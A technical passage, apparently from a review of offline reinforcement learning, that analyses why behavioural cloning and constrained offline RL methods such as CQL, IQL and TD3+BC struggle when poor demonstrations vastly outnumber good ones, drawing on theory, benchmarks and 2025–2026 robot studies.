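Equal weights do not account for some behaviours being harder to learn than others. An existing method, Remix, adjusts the weights during training to favour behaviours whose error is furthest above that of a reference policy trained on the unweighted log. Parekh and colleagues propose a different reference for each behaviour, the lowest error that any weighting of the log can achieve on it. To find this minimum, their method takes a training step with the current weights, measures the error on that behaviour, and changes the weights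 in the direction that would have reduced the error. This direction comes from a meta-gradient, which is a gradient computed through the training step itself. The method then sets the final weights so that the gap between error and minimum is the same for every behaviour.

The comparison used logs in which two thirds of the demonstrations were optimal and one third suboptimal. For the block task, Remix gave the suboptimal group a weight of 0.53, and a version with every reference set to zero gave it 0.50. Both did worse than plain cloning. The new method cut the weight to 0.06 and did better. Its success rate was significantly higher than the zero-reference version's at all three block positions, and higher than Remix's at two. On the drawer and slider, it gave the suboptimal data a similar weight, but the differences between methods were not significant (p = 0.18).

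Unlike the running example, these logs had a good majority, and the method never uses rewards. It requires the demonstrations to be grouped, but has no information about which group is better. It measures how accurately the robot imitates each group, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that accurate imitation does not always lead to success at the task. If the 990 bad trajectories were as easy to imitate as the ten good ones, the method would have no basis for favouring the good ones.

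If the good and bad groups in the running example had equal weight, a cloned table would still earn only (100 + 10)/2 = 55. A policy that outputs an average would choose the action 0 where the two groups choose −1 and +1, which could be worse than copying the majority. To earn close to 100, the learner needs a signal for which trajectories or steps to favour, such as their returns or a classifier that recognises expert-like steps.

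## Why do reward labels not rescue offline RL?

Offline RL uses the rewards that cloning ignores, so it should be able to tell the ten good trajectories in the running example from the 990 bad ones. Yet in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Hong and colleagues found that leading algorithms hardly improve on a log's average return when bad trajectories dominate it. The reason lies in the constrained objective from the first section, which most of these algorithms share, explicitly or in effect:

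maximise: estimated return − α × distance from the log

Rewards determine the first term, but the second depends on how often the behaviour policy took each action, so a large enough majority of bad actions can outweigh a reward. Hong and colleagues, in their paper on trajectory weighting, describe such algorithms as anchored to the behaviour policy. Some aim to guarantee a return at least as high as that policy's, which gives little assurance when the policy is poor. In the running example, that return is 10.9.

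### How large an advantage outweighs the majority

A common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages ln(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)) over the learned policy's actions, so it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours actions that are rare under μ. In a single state with fixed Q-values, the learner then maximises

Σ π(a|s) · Q(s, a) − α · Σ π(a|s) · ln(π(a|s)/μ(a|s))

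where both sums run over the actions. As with cloning, moving a little probability between actions gains nothing at the maximum, so Q(s, a) − α · ln(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)) must be the same for every recorded action. Solving for π gives

π(a|s) = μ(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The learned policy is the behaviour policy with each action's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its Q-value.

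Suppose that a state has one good action, with a share p of the log, and one bad action with the remaining 1 − p. Let Δ be the advantage of the good action, meaning its Q-value minus that of the bad one. Then

π(good)/π(bad) = p/(1 − p) · exp(Δ/α)

The good action becomes the likelier one only if

Δ > α · ln((1 − p)/p)

At p = 0.01, the logarithm is about 4.6, so the advantage must exceed 4.6α. With an advantage of 1, the policy takes the good action about 3% of the time at α = 1, 7% at α = 0.5, 60% at α = 0.2 and more than 99% at α = 0.1.

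As with cloning, a larger log in the same proportions would not help, because this condition does not depend on the log's size. The share of good actions affects the threshold only logarithmically. If that share fell from 1% to 0.1%, the threshold would rise from 4.6α to 6.9α, so a modest cut in α could offset a much larger majority of bad actions.

A similar condition holds when the actions in a state follow a power law. The most common action is then k^η times as frequent as the action of rank k, which overtakes it only with an advantage above α · η · ln k. For the hundredth most common action, this is 4.6α at η = 1 and 9.2α at η = 2. (The power law that Jiang and colleagues assume ranks states and not actions, so it does not imply this pattern within a state.)

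### The penalties in IQL, CQL and TD3+BC

IQL has no explicit penalty, but its last step leads to the same formula. It clones the recorded actions with weights of exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α), where V(s) is the estimated value of the state. In a table, this multiplies each action's count by its weight, and V(s) cancels because it is the same for every action in the state. To outweigh 990 bad actions, ten good ones therefore each need more than 99 times the weight of a bad one, which again means an advantage above 4.6α. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) makes the same link between the KL solution and IQL.

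CQL penalises rare actions more steeply. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, write the effect of one CQL update as a change of −α(π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1) in the Q-value. If the current policy takes both actions half the time, a good action with a 1% share loses 49α, while the bad one gains about 0.5α. Averaging this change over the policy's actions gives the distance that CQL penalises. With this distance in place of the KL divergence, the good action becomes the likelier one when

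Δ > α · (1/p − 1/(1 − p))

which is about 99α at p = 0.01. The values of α in different algorithms are not directly comparable, but the dependence on p is. Cutting the good share from 1% to 0.1% multiplies this threshold by ten, whereas the KL threshold rises by half.

Averaged over the log, TD3+BC's squared penalty equals the squared distance between the policy's action and the mean recorded action, plus a constant. Choi and colleagues prove that, with a fixed Q-function, TD3+BC's policy step therefore trades off the Q-value against closeness to this mean.

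Take the earlier case in which 99% of the actions are −1 and 1% are +1, with a mean of −0.98. The log has no actions in between, so suppose the network interpolates with a straight line, Q(a) = a/2, which makes +1 better than −1 by 1. Maximising a/2 − α(a + 0.98)² gives the action

a = −0.98 + 1/(4α)

up to a limit of +1. The result is −0.73 at α = 1 and 0.27 at α = 0.2, and it reaches +1 only when α falls to about 0.13. On the way, it passes through actions that nobody took. In the earlier steering example, α ≈ 0.26 sends the car straight into the obstacle. A more accurate Q-function, with a dip at 0, might not help either. Training moves the policy uphill in small steps, so a policy that begins near −0.98 would tend to settle close to −1.

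### Why one strength does not fit every state

In a task with only one state, a suitably small α should be enough to handle the imbalance. With exact action frequencies in a table, the KL solution gives unseen actions zero probability at any α, and as α approaches zero it selects the recorded action with the highest Q-value. Singh and colleagues make a similar argument for CQL. The difficulty arises in tasks with many states and imperfect Q-values.

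Suppose that in state A, the good action makes up 1% of the logged actions and has an advantage of Δ. In state B, the good action makes up 99% and the other 1% are mistakes, but the value estimate for the mistake is too high, so it looks better than the good action by e. Under a KL penalty with weight α, the policy favours the good action in A only if Δ is above 4.6α, and keeps to the good action in B only if e is below 4.6α. One value of α can satisfy both conditions only when e is smaller than Δ. A skewed log makes this less likely, because rarely visited states have few recorded steps to correct their estimates and so tend to have the largest errors.

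The true advantages can also differ greatly between decisions even when the returns are the same, as the two versions of the running example used for cloning show. If the good and bad policies diverge at the first step, the difference of 90 in return depends on one action, and any α below about 19.6 is small enough. If they share all their states, each good action has an advantage of only 0.09, and α must be below about 0.02. At α = 1, the learned policy would return almost 100 in the first case and about 11 in the second.

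Jiang and colleagues show the conflict in a grid world with four rooms connected by single-cell doorways. The agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a goal in the last room and nothing before that. The controller that generated the log chose the correct move 10% of the time at first, rising to 100% along the way. The log therefore contains a lot of data from the first room, most of it poor, and only a little from the last room, nearly all of it good. With α = 5, CQL gets out of the first room but fails in the last, where unreliable Q-values lead it away from the good moves. With α = 20, it follows the good moves in the last room but also copies the poor ones in the first.

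Jiang and colleagues show only these two settings, so a value in between might have worked. Singh and colleagues tried a wider range in a larger maze of wide rooms and narrow corridors. The behaviour policy always moved towards the goal in the corridors, but in the rooms it mixed random moves with a strong tendency to go the wrong way. Neighbouring cells had similar inputs, which makes errors in the Q-values more likely. CQL and advantage-weighted cloning got stuck at every strength tested, while a version of CQL with a constraint that varies by state succeeded in 80% of attempts. The log covered the maze roughly evenly, so differences in the quality and variety of actions from place to place are enough to cause the conflict, even when no states are much rarer than others.

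Weakening the constraint also lowers scores on standard benchmarks. Choi and colleagues trained TD3+BC on nine D4RL locomotion logs at many constraint strengths. In the notation used here, the average score was 66.6 for α of at least 1/3, 41.9 for α between 1/20 and 1/3, and 19.3 for smaller α.

They also trained chains of four policies, in which the first stays close to the log and each of the others stays close to its predecessor. In the middle range, TD3+BC averaged 41.9 and the chains reached 79.9. In the tabular case with a KL penalty and fixed Q-values, such a chain would add nothing, because two steps at strength α give the same policy as one step at α/2. In TD3+BC, however, the policies also affect how the Q-values are learned. Only the first policy in the chain supplies actions for the Bellman update, so value learning can remain close to the log while the final policy moves further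 away.

This may explain much of the gain. When Choi and colleagues tied each later policy to the first one instead of to its predecessor, the average score rose slightly, by 0.73 points. Most D4RL logs are far less skewed than the running example, so these scores do not show whether a chain of policies could escape a 99% majority of bad behaviour.

### Differential concentrability and the limit on improvement

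Singh and colleagues measure how unevenly a constraint bears on different states with a quantity they call differential concentrability, C. Let D(s) be the distance between the learned policy and the behaviour policy in state s, and d(s) the fraction of the log's steps in that state. Then

C = E[(√(D(s₁)/d(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/d(s₂)))²]

where E averages over pairs of states that the learned policy visits. Jiang and colleagues adapt the definition by taking one state from the well-covered part of the log and the other from the poorly covered part.

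The AntMaze counts given earlier show how large this difference can be. If the starting area and the target area are each treated as one state, and the policy differs from the log by D = 1 in both, the squared difference for a million-step log is about 93 in the standard medium maze and about 46,000 in the most skewed version. To reduce it to zero in the most skewed version, the policy would have to stay about 4,300 times closer to the log in the target area than in the starting area.

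Both papers use C to limit how far the learned policy can improve on the behaviour policy, even with the best possible α. With the constants collected into A and B, the bound is

J(π) − J(μ) ≤ max h(α)/(1 − γ)², over every α with A · √C − α · B ≤ ζ

Here J is the expected return, γ is the discount factor, and h is a function that decreases as α grows. ζ is the largest loss, compared with the behaviour policy, that the user is willing to risk. The quantity A shrinks as the log gets larger, and B is proportional to the average distance between the two policies. A log with a large C needs a large α to keep the risk below ζ, but a large α lowers h(α) and so reduces the possible improvement. A smaller α increases the risk of doing worse than the log.

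Jiang and colleagues take their proof from Singh and colleagues, but the proof uses the original definition of C, not the one Jiang and colleagues adapted. The proof also has a gap, because one step relies on the square of the average of √(D/d) being at least as large as C, which is not always true. If the policy visits ten states equally often, and √(D/d) is 1 in one of them and 0 in the other nine, the square of the average is 0.01 but C is 0.18. The lemma behind this step is correct for sums, but converting it to averages introduces a factor that shrinks as the number of states grows. The formula is therefore more useful as a description of the trade-off than as a numerical limit.

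The resulting advice, to stay close to the log in rare states and move away from it in common ones, also depends on rare states containing good behaviour. In the version of the running example where good and bad policies share all their states, the good action has a 1% share in each one, so varying the constraint by how often a state appears would not help find it.

### What happened on AntMaze

Jiang and colleagues found that in the medium-sized AntMaze, CQL's score fell from about 60 to 20 and TD3+BC's from about 20 to 0 as the logs became more skewed, from "Easy" to "Hard". Over the same range, the number of steps in the target area dropped from 800 to 90. At "Hard+", with only 21 such steps, every method failed, including the CQL variant that Jiang and colleagues propose.

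Jiang and colleagues chose α, which sets the strength of the constraint, by trying several values for each method. For CQL on AntMaze, they used 5, the lowest value they tried, at every level of skew, so a weaker constraint might have done better. Most of the data was also bad only for reaching the test destination, since the controller was heading competently for other destinations. They attribute part of the loss to uniform sampling, which leaves larger value errors in rarely sampled states. Performance fell steeply as skew increased, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of having fewer useful steps.

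### When the log's coverage does the work of rewards

In some logs, the reward labels have little effect on how well the learned policy performs. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in D4RL logs and in logs from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms, including IQL and CQL. On several logs, policies trained on the wrong rewards did better than both the behaviour policy and cloning, and in a few cases they also beat policies trained on the true rewards.

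In the Hopper task, an episode ends when the robot falls, so longer trajectories usually have higher returns. Offline algorithms are pessimistic about situations outside the log, so they favour actions that keep the robot in recorded states for a long time. Here that means staying upright, whatever the reward labels are. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the reward it is given, right or wrong, among the policies that stay within the recorded states and actions. If all those policies are nearly optimal under the true reward, training on a wrong reward does little damage.

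The effect was much weaker where the log contained many ways to survive. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, and in most cases policies trained with wrong rewards did no better than cloning. On its medium-expert log, where trajectories score anywhere from 0 to nearly 100, policies got worse as the rewards differed more from the true ones. True rewards were also necessary on the medium-replay logs for Hopper and Walker2d, which contain varied behaviour. On the Walker2d logs, CQL failed almost completely with wrong rewards, while IQL was generally more robust.

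The running example resembles HalfCheetah in that all 1,000 trajectories have the same length. A policy that returns 10 can therefore stay within the logged data just as well as one that returns 100. Survival gives the learner no reason to prefer the good behaviour, and the higher frequency of bad behaviour biases the learner towards it.

Li and colleagues suggest measuring how favourable a log's coverage is by dividing the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the lowest return of the policies trained on wrong rewards. If the lowest return in the running example were 10, the ratio would be 100/(100 − 10), or about 1.1. The ratio would be infinite for a log where training on wrong rewards did not lower the return.

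Coverage can also favour behaviour the user doesn't want, and Li and colleagues warn that offline RL may then fail even with correct rewards. For example, operators at a plant might stop every trial of an efficient but unfamiliar setting after a few minutes. The log would then contain long trajectories only for the ordinary settings, and pessimism would bias the learner toward those settings, whatever rewards the short trials earned.

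This warning seems to conflict with another result in the same paper, that correct rewards are enough if the log covers the states and actions of an optimal policy. But that guarantee holds only if the log is also large. Ten good trajectories may meet the mathematical definition of coverage and still be too few to estimate Q-values reliably.

The experiments also show that a high score on a benchmark such as a Hopper log may come mostly from the log's coverage, so it does not prove that the algorithm used the rewards to overcome poor data. Li and colleagues recommend also training on wrong rewards to find out how much of the score comes from the reward labels.

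### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Results from newer experiments are mixed on whether offline RL policies still perform near the log's average. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, Su, Luo and Zhang (2025) tested Cal-QL, a more recent relative of CQL, on Hopper. They built one log from the full training history of SAC, an online algorithm, and others from the best policy SAC found. The table compares these with two D4RL logs, whose scores come from the original Cal-QL paper. A score of 100 corresponds to SAC's performance after 1.5 million steps.

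| Log | Steps | Average return | RPSV | Cal-QL's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC's training history | 1,000,000 | 49.6 | 1,353 | 54.2 |
| D4RL medium | 1,000,000 | 50.6 | 92 | 103.0 |
| Best SAC policy, small log | 200,000 | 122.3 | 8 | 27.8 |
| Best SAC policy, large log | 1,000,000 | 103.9 | 379 | 72.5 |
| D4RL expert | 1,000,000 | 125.7 | 11 | 66.6 |

The first two logs have almost the same average return, but Cal-QL doubled that average on one and barely exceeded it on the other. Su and colleagues suggest that Cal-QL's conservatism prevents it from using the few high-return episodes in the training history. The last three rows make this explanation less certain. Cal-QL scored far below the average return on those logs, although in two of them the returns barely rose above the average. Skew cannot be the cause on those two, so Cal-QL may have had other difficulties with Hopper.

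IQL did much better on training histories that Su and colleagues gathered in the same way. It scored 108.4 when they used 50,000 extra simulator steps to test policies from the training run and select the best one. In a separate comparison without such tests, it scored 80.7. Both scores are well above 50, so an algorithm can beat the log's average. This log also had a much higher proportion of good behaviour than one with a good share of 0.01.

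Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, compared IQL, which uses reward labels, with plain cloning on logs from 16 simulated walking robots. In the hardest logs, 70% of the steps came from the early, poor phase of training and 30% from the late phase. When one policy controlled all 16 robots, IQL scored 36.6 against 30.5 for cloning on forward walking, but 38.7 against 41.4 on backward walking. The reward labels therefore helped only on forward walking, and both methods scored far below the roughly 63 forwards and 67 backwards that they reached with expert data.

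Sharing one network among the robots also had large effects. On forward walking, the score for the two-legged Unitree H1 fell from 54.5 with its own network to 6.0 with the shared one, while the score for the four-legged Unitree Go2 rose from 13.8 to 52.4. Abe and colleagues attribute the drops in score to robots whose data push the shared network in conflicting directions.

When each robot had its own network, IQL trained on the 70% poor logs came within 4% of its expert-data score, or exceeded it, on nine of the 16 robots, but reached less than a third of that score on the other seven. The mixture was nominally the same for all 16, with a good share of 0.3, which puts the KL threshold at only about 0.85α, so the good share alone could not have predicted which robots would learn to walk.

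## Does the number of good examples matter, or their share?

Adding bad trajectories to a log lowers the share of good ones but leaves their number unchanged. If only the number mattered, the ten good trajectories in the running example would be as useful among 99,990 bad ones as among 990. Theory largely supports the view that only the number matters for learners that use rewards and allow for uncertainty. In practice the share still matters, because training draws a limited number of examples and the learner picks up rare ones more slowly.

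### Coverage of the good policy

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure how well a log covers a policy with a number called single-policy concentrability, C. Let g(s, a) be the fraction of the good policy's steps in which it takes action a in state s, and m(s, a) the same fraction for the log. C is the smallest number that satisfies

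g(s, a) / m(s, a) ≤ C

for every state and action. If all trajectories are equally long, the good ones supply a fraction p of the log's steps, so m(s, a) is at least p · g(s, a) and C is at most 1/p. In the running example, C is therefore at most 100, whatever the bad trajectories contain.

A single decision with rewards between 0 and 1 is enough to show how a learner can use this coverage. Choosing the action with the highest average reward is risky, because an action that the log shows only once may have been lucky. Rashidinejad and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from each average:

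b(a) = √(ln(2A/δ) / (2n(a)))

Here A is the number of actions, n(a) is how often the log shows action a, and δ is the accepted chance of error, set to 1 divided by the log's size. The learner picks the action with the highest average reward after the penalty. This form of pessimism depends on counts, not shares. The table shows how far the good action's average reward must exceed the bad one's before the learner picks it. The last column gives the threshold for the KL penalty from the previous section.

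| Good samples | Bad samples | Good share | Lead needed, count-based penalty | Lead needed, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 1% | 0.58 | 4.6α |
| 10 | 9,900 | 0.1% | 0.70 | 6.9α |
| 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 0.21 | 4.6α |

Ten times more data in the same proportions reduces the required lead from 0.58 to 0.21, but does not help the KL learner. Ten times more bad data, with no added good data, raises the required lead only to 0.70, and most of that rise occurs because δ shrinks as the log grows. If δ were fixed at 0.001, the required lead would never exceed 0.64, however many bad samples were added.

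Imitation, which here means choosing the most common action, depends on the good action's share of the log. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when the good action makes up more than half of the log, imitation's error shrinks exponentially with the amount of data. Once C exceeds 2, the good action may be in the minority and imitation fails completely, while the pessimistic learner's error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. However, if the penalty is large enough to swamp the rewards, the pessimistic learner also picks the most common action, so its success depends on the share too.

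When there are many states, imitation can fail even if most of the examples are good, because the bad ones may be concentrated in a few states. For any C between 1 and 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a problem in which choosing the most common action in each state loses at least C − 1, even with unlimited data.

### From one decision to many

For tasks with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract a similar penalty in every Bellman update. With S states, N recorded steps and a discount factor γ, the learned policy's expected shortfall is at most about

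√(S · C / ((1 − γ)⁵ · N))

leaving out constants and logarithms. Replacing C with its upper limit of 1/p gives

√(S / ((1 − γ)⁵ · pN))

The product pN is the number of good steps, which is 10,000 in the running example. Adding bad trajectories lowers p and raises N but leaves pN the same, so the guarantee doesn't change apart from the logarithms. Pooled imitation, by contrast, has a permanent shortfall that depends on p.

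Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove a lower limit for every algorithm. For a given C, the worst-case shortfall is at least of the order √(S · (C − 1) / ((1 − γ)³ · N)). With C = 1/p, the fraction (C − 1)/N becomes (1 − p)/(pN), which again depends almost entirely on the number of good steps, pN, when good data are rare. Extra bad data therefore do not help much in the worst case either. Later work has closed most of the gap between the two limits, and *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes as settled the question of how much data model-based methods need under such partial coverage.

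According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the log covers well, even if that policy is not the best possible one.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes a finite number of states, a table instead of a neural network, and independent samples. Consecutive steps of a trajectory are not independent, so ten trajectories contain less varied information than 10,000 independent steps. The data must also cover everywhere the good policy goes, although Rashidinejad and colleagues say a version of the result allows small gaps.

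Even under these assumptions, the bound is too loose to be useful for ten trajectories. With 1,000 states, γ = 0.99 and 10,000 good steps, it is about 32,000, while the shortfall cannot exceed 100. The bound depends on the number of good steps, not their share, but it does not show that ten good trajectories are enough.

With neural networks, good coverage is not always enough. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) describes a problem that looks easy. The learner has only four candidate Q-functions, one of which is correct, and applying the Bellman update to any candidate gives a function that is also on the list. The log covers the best policy with C no larger than 2.

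The task starts with a choice between two actions, one of which has a slightly higher chance of an immediate reward. That action leads, through one of many intermediate states, to a final state where the logged action earns a reward. The other leads to a final state where only an action missing from the log earns the full reward. To choose safely, the learner must find out where each first action leads.

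The log consists of separate steps, so the learner can connect the start to the end only if the same intermediate state appears both as a destination and as a starting point. This takes on the order of √S samples. The learner can instead detect the small difference Δ between the first rewards, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. With enough intermediate states and a small enough Δ, no fixed amount of data is enough. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for longer tasks where the log holds whole trajectories.

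They also prove that learning is possible under extra conditions, such as a clear gap in value between the best action and the next best. One result is the first guarantee for CQL outside the tabular setting. The argument from pN therefore extends to some problems that use neural networks, but it requires conditions beyond coverage.

### How often training draws a good step

The guarantees also assume that the learner makes full use of its data. Deep offline RL instead trains on small random batches, so the share of good examples matters again. With a log of a million steps and batches of 256, a given step is drawn about once in 3,900 updates, or 256 times in a million updates. Adding 99 million bad steps to the log reduces that to two or three times on average, and about 8% of the good steps, or nearly 800 of the 10,000, are never drawn.

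The effect is worse when a reward has to spread backwards through Bellman updates. Suppose a good trajectory earns its whole return of 100 at the last step, and a table stores the Q-values. When the last step is sampled, its Q-value becomes 100. The reward reaches the second-to-last step only if that step is sampled afterwards, then the step before that, and so on back to the start.

Each of these steps is sampled about once every 3,900 updates. In a million updates, the reward therefore travels back about 256 of the trajectory's 1,000 steps, but only two or three in the log with 99 million extra steps. Reaching the first step takes about 3.9 million updates in the smaller log and 390 million in the larger one.

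These figures are only a rough guide to deep learning. A neural network spreads value faster than a table, because an update for one state also changes the estimates for similar states, and the other good trajectories may pass through the same states. However, each update usually moves an estimate only part of the way to its target. Training for 100 times as long would restore the original number of draws, so the imbalance adds computing time but loses no information. But long offline training is risky, as the learning curves that rise and then collapse show.

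Jiang and colleagues looked for this effect in AntMaze. While training CQL on a moderately skewed log, they tracked 500 state-action pairs near the start, where data were plentiful, and 500 near the goal, where they were scarce. They measured the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between a Q-value and the right-hand side of its Bellman update. The average error was smaller near the start, which they attribute to uniform sampling. However, AntMaze gives a reward only at the goal, so Q-values and their errors may be larger there even in a balanced log, and the comparison does not separate the two causes.

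Prioritised replay, which draws steps with large TD errors more often, lowered the final score when Jiang and colleagues added it to CQL on their least skewed medium-maze log. They suggest that drawing some steps more often changes the behaviour policy that the learner in effect trains on. This policy keeps shifting as the errors change and drifts away from the one that produced the log, which leads to more wrong value estimates. An online agent can correct such estimates by gathering new experience, which may be why prioritised replay helped somewhat on rare objects in Chan and colleagues' experiments.

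Jiang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. Another possibility is that a large TD error often marks a noisy or overestimated value rather than a useful step. Prioritised replay also ignores returns, so in a log like the running example it could favour bad steps as easily as good ones.

### Rare examples and the optimiser

Learning can be slow on rare examples even when every update uses the whole log. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained the language model GPT-2 Small to predict the next word. Gradient descent, which changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss, made little or no progress on infrequent words. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each parameter's change separately. It made progress on both frequent and infrequent words.

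To check that the imbalance was the cause, they altered MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, so each group made up half of the data. With full batches, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, while Adam improved on both groups. Random sampling can't explain this result, because every update included every image.

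A simplified calculation shows the reason. Suppose that each class k makes up a fraction πₖ of the data and has its own parameter, whose ideal value is 0. With a squared loss and step size λ, gradient descent multiplies the parameter by 1 − λπₖ at each update. If λ is much larger than 1/πₖ for the most common class, training on that class becomes unstable.

If good behaviour made up 1% of the data and bad behaviour 99%, and each had its own parameter, one update could fit the bad behaviour exactly, but the error on the good behaviour's parameter would take about 69 updates to halve. At a good share of 0.01%, it would take about 6,900. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, moves every parameter by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss, so the size of each update doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is.

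Kunstner and colleagues study a simple classifier in which each class has its own input. They prove that under gradient descent, the loss on class k falls in proportion to 1/(πₖt), where πₖ is the class's share of the data and t is the training time. A class that is 100 times rarer therefore takes 100 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on the class's frequency. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped gradient descent, although it changes what the model is trained to do.

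Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, work out how training time depends on the exponent η of the power law that word frequencies follow. Their linear model predicts the next word from the current one, using a vocabulary of d words and a squared loss. The table gives the number of updates needed to cut the excess loss to a fraction ε of its initial value, for large d and omitting constants.

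| Exponent η | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | d^η · log(1/ε) | (1/ε)^(1/(2 − 4η)) |
| Exactly 1/2 | √d · log(1/ε) | d^((1 − ε)/2) |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | d^η · log(1/ε) | √(d/ε) |
| Exactly 1 (Zipf's law) | d^(1 − ε) | √(d/ε) |
| Above 1 | (1/ε)^(η/(η − 1)) | √(d/ε) |

For a vocabulary of 32,000 words and ε = 0.1, the formulas for η = 1 give about 11,000 updates for gradient descent and 570 for sign descent. On real web text with a vocabulary of that size, both methods came close to the predicted curves. At η = 2, gradient descent is faster, needing about 100 updates at any vocabulary size, compared with 570 for sign descent.

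A steeper power law does not necessarily make rare cases easier to learn. At η = 2, a learner can cut the average loss by nine tenths by fitting only the ten most common words. If the good behaviour is among the rare cases, the training loss can be very low even when the policy performs poorly.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to offline RL. Deep RL programs commonly use Adam already, so plain gradient descent is unlikely to explain most of their failures on imbalanced logs. Neither paper studies Q-values, and Kunstner and Bach leave out random batches and momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. If 0.01% of steps are good, only about one in 40 batches of 256 steps contains a good one, and Adam cannot rescale a signal that is absent from the batch.

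A better optimiser also reaches only the minimum of the loss it is given, and for behavioural cloning that minimum still copies the majority.

### Why repetition has limits

Drawing good examples more often can make up for rare draws and slow optimisation, but it adds no information. In the single decision with ten good samples, copying each one 100 times would shrink the penalty for the good action from 0.64 to about 0.07. The average would still come from ten outcomes and be just as uncertain, so the smaller penalty would make the learner overconfident.

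Two robot studies from 2026 show this limit in practice. All their demonstrations are competent, so their logs have no equivalent of the 990 bad trajectories, and the imbalance is between common and rare tasks. In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose ten tasks for a simulated robot arm from the LIBERO benchmark. The full log has 435 demonstrations, 38 to 47 per task. The skewed log has 154, with 46 for the most common task and five for the rarest, putting a wine bottle on a rack.

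They trained MiniVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Average success was about 52% with the full log and 26.5% with the skewed one. They then drew each task during training with probability proportional to n^q, where n is the task's number of demonstrations and a smaller q favours rare tasks. Success was 25.1% at q = 0.75 and q = 0.5, and 27.1% at q = 0.25. At q = 0.25, the rarest task's share of the draws rose from 3% to 8%, but it still had only five demonstrations.

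Zhu and colleagues trace the failures to the phase in which the arm approaches the object. On the seven rarer tasks, the risk of failing in this phase was about four times as high with the skewed log as with the full one. Among attempts that got past this phase, the risk of failing later was 1.6 times as high. They conclude that the policy has not learned where objects are in relation to the arm.

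The ratios exaggerate the difference between the phases because failures to approach were rare to begin with. According to the per-task results, the average failure rate rose by about 30 percentage points in both phases, from 13% to 44% in the approach phase and from 51% to 81% afterwards.

One remedy is to create new examples by taking the approach phase from demonstrations of common tasks, replacing the object with one from a rare task, and adding an instruction to approach that object. Adding six such examples per task raised average success from 26.5% to 36.1%, but adding nine raised it only to 32.0%. On a real robot with six tasks, the method raised success from 39.1% to 54.1%.

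In *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed two objects on either side of a container and trained policies with up to 20 times as many demonstrations for one object as for the other. When told to fetch the rarer object, the arm moved towards the common one more often as the ratio grew. Hiding the relevant parts of the image made the policy favour the common object even more. Swapping which object was common reversed the preference, so the cause was not a general bias to one side. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the higher ratios also meant fewer demonstrations of the rare task, so the test does not separate the effect of the number of demonstrations from the effect of their share.

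Their method adds no demonstrations. During training, it hides the 10% of the image that seems most relevant to both the instruction and the action, then predicts the action again. It subtracts 0.3 times this prediction from the ordinary one and trains the difference to match the demonstrated action. This encourages the policy to rely more on the image and less on patterns learned from common tasks. The extra training has full weight for the rarest task and none for the most common one.

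On a log with the same task counts as in *Beyond the Majority*, the method raised MiniVLA's average success from 40.8% to 53.0%. The average on the three rarest tasks rose from 16.2% to 23.5%, but most of this gain came from one task, and success on the rarest rose only from 0% to 2.4%. On two real robot arms, each tested with two models, average success was 6 to 8 percentage points higher than with the method of Zhu and colleagues. These gains suggest that changing the training objective can help a learner get more out of the same few examples, although the robot still learned very little about the wine rack from five demonstrations.

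The two studies found opposite effects of data from other tasks on a common task. The most common task has 46 demonstrations in both the full and the skewed log, but these make up 11% of the full log and 30% of the skewed one. With the larger share, the task's success rate fell from 78.9% to 56.7% in Zhu and colleagues' experiments and rose from 56.6% to 68.4% in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

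## Can bad examples teach a policy what to avoid?

A learner can train against bad behaviour instead of copying it or filtering it out, by raising the probability of recorded successes and lowering that of recorded failures. Most research on this concerns language models that learn from stored attempts at problems, which a checker has marked right or wrong. In that setting, a log like the running example would hold ten right attempts and 990 wrong ones. Whether the wrong attempts help depends largely on how long training keeps lowering their probability.

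### Why old failures can wreck a model

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts a policy's parameters directly to raise the expected reward. Let the reward R be 1 for a right attempt and −1 for a wrong one. For each attempt τ, REINFORCE changes the parameters in proportion to

R(τ) · ∇log π(τ)

where ∇log π(τ) is the direction that raises the attempt's log-probability fastest. If the current policy produced the attempts, the average of these changes is the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest.

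If an older policy μ produced them, the same formula maximises something else:

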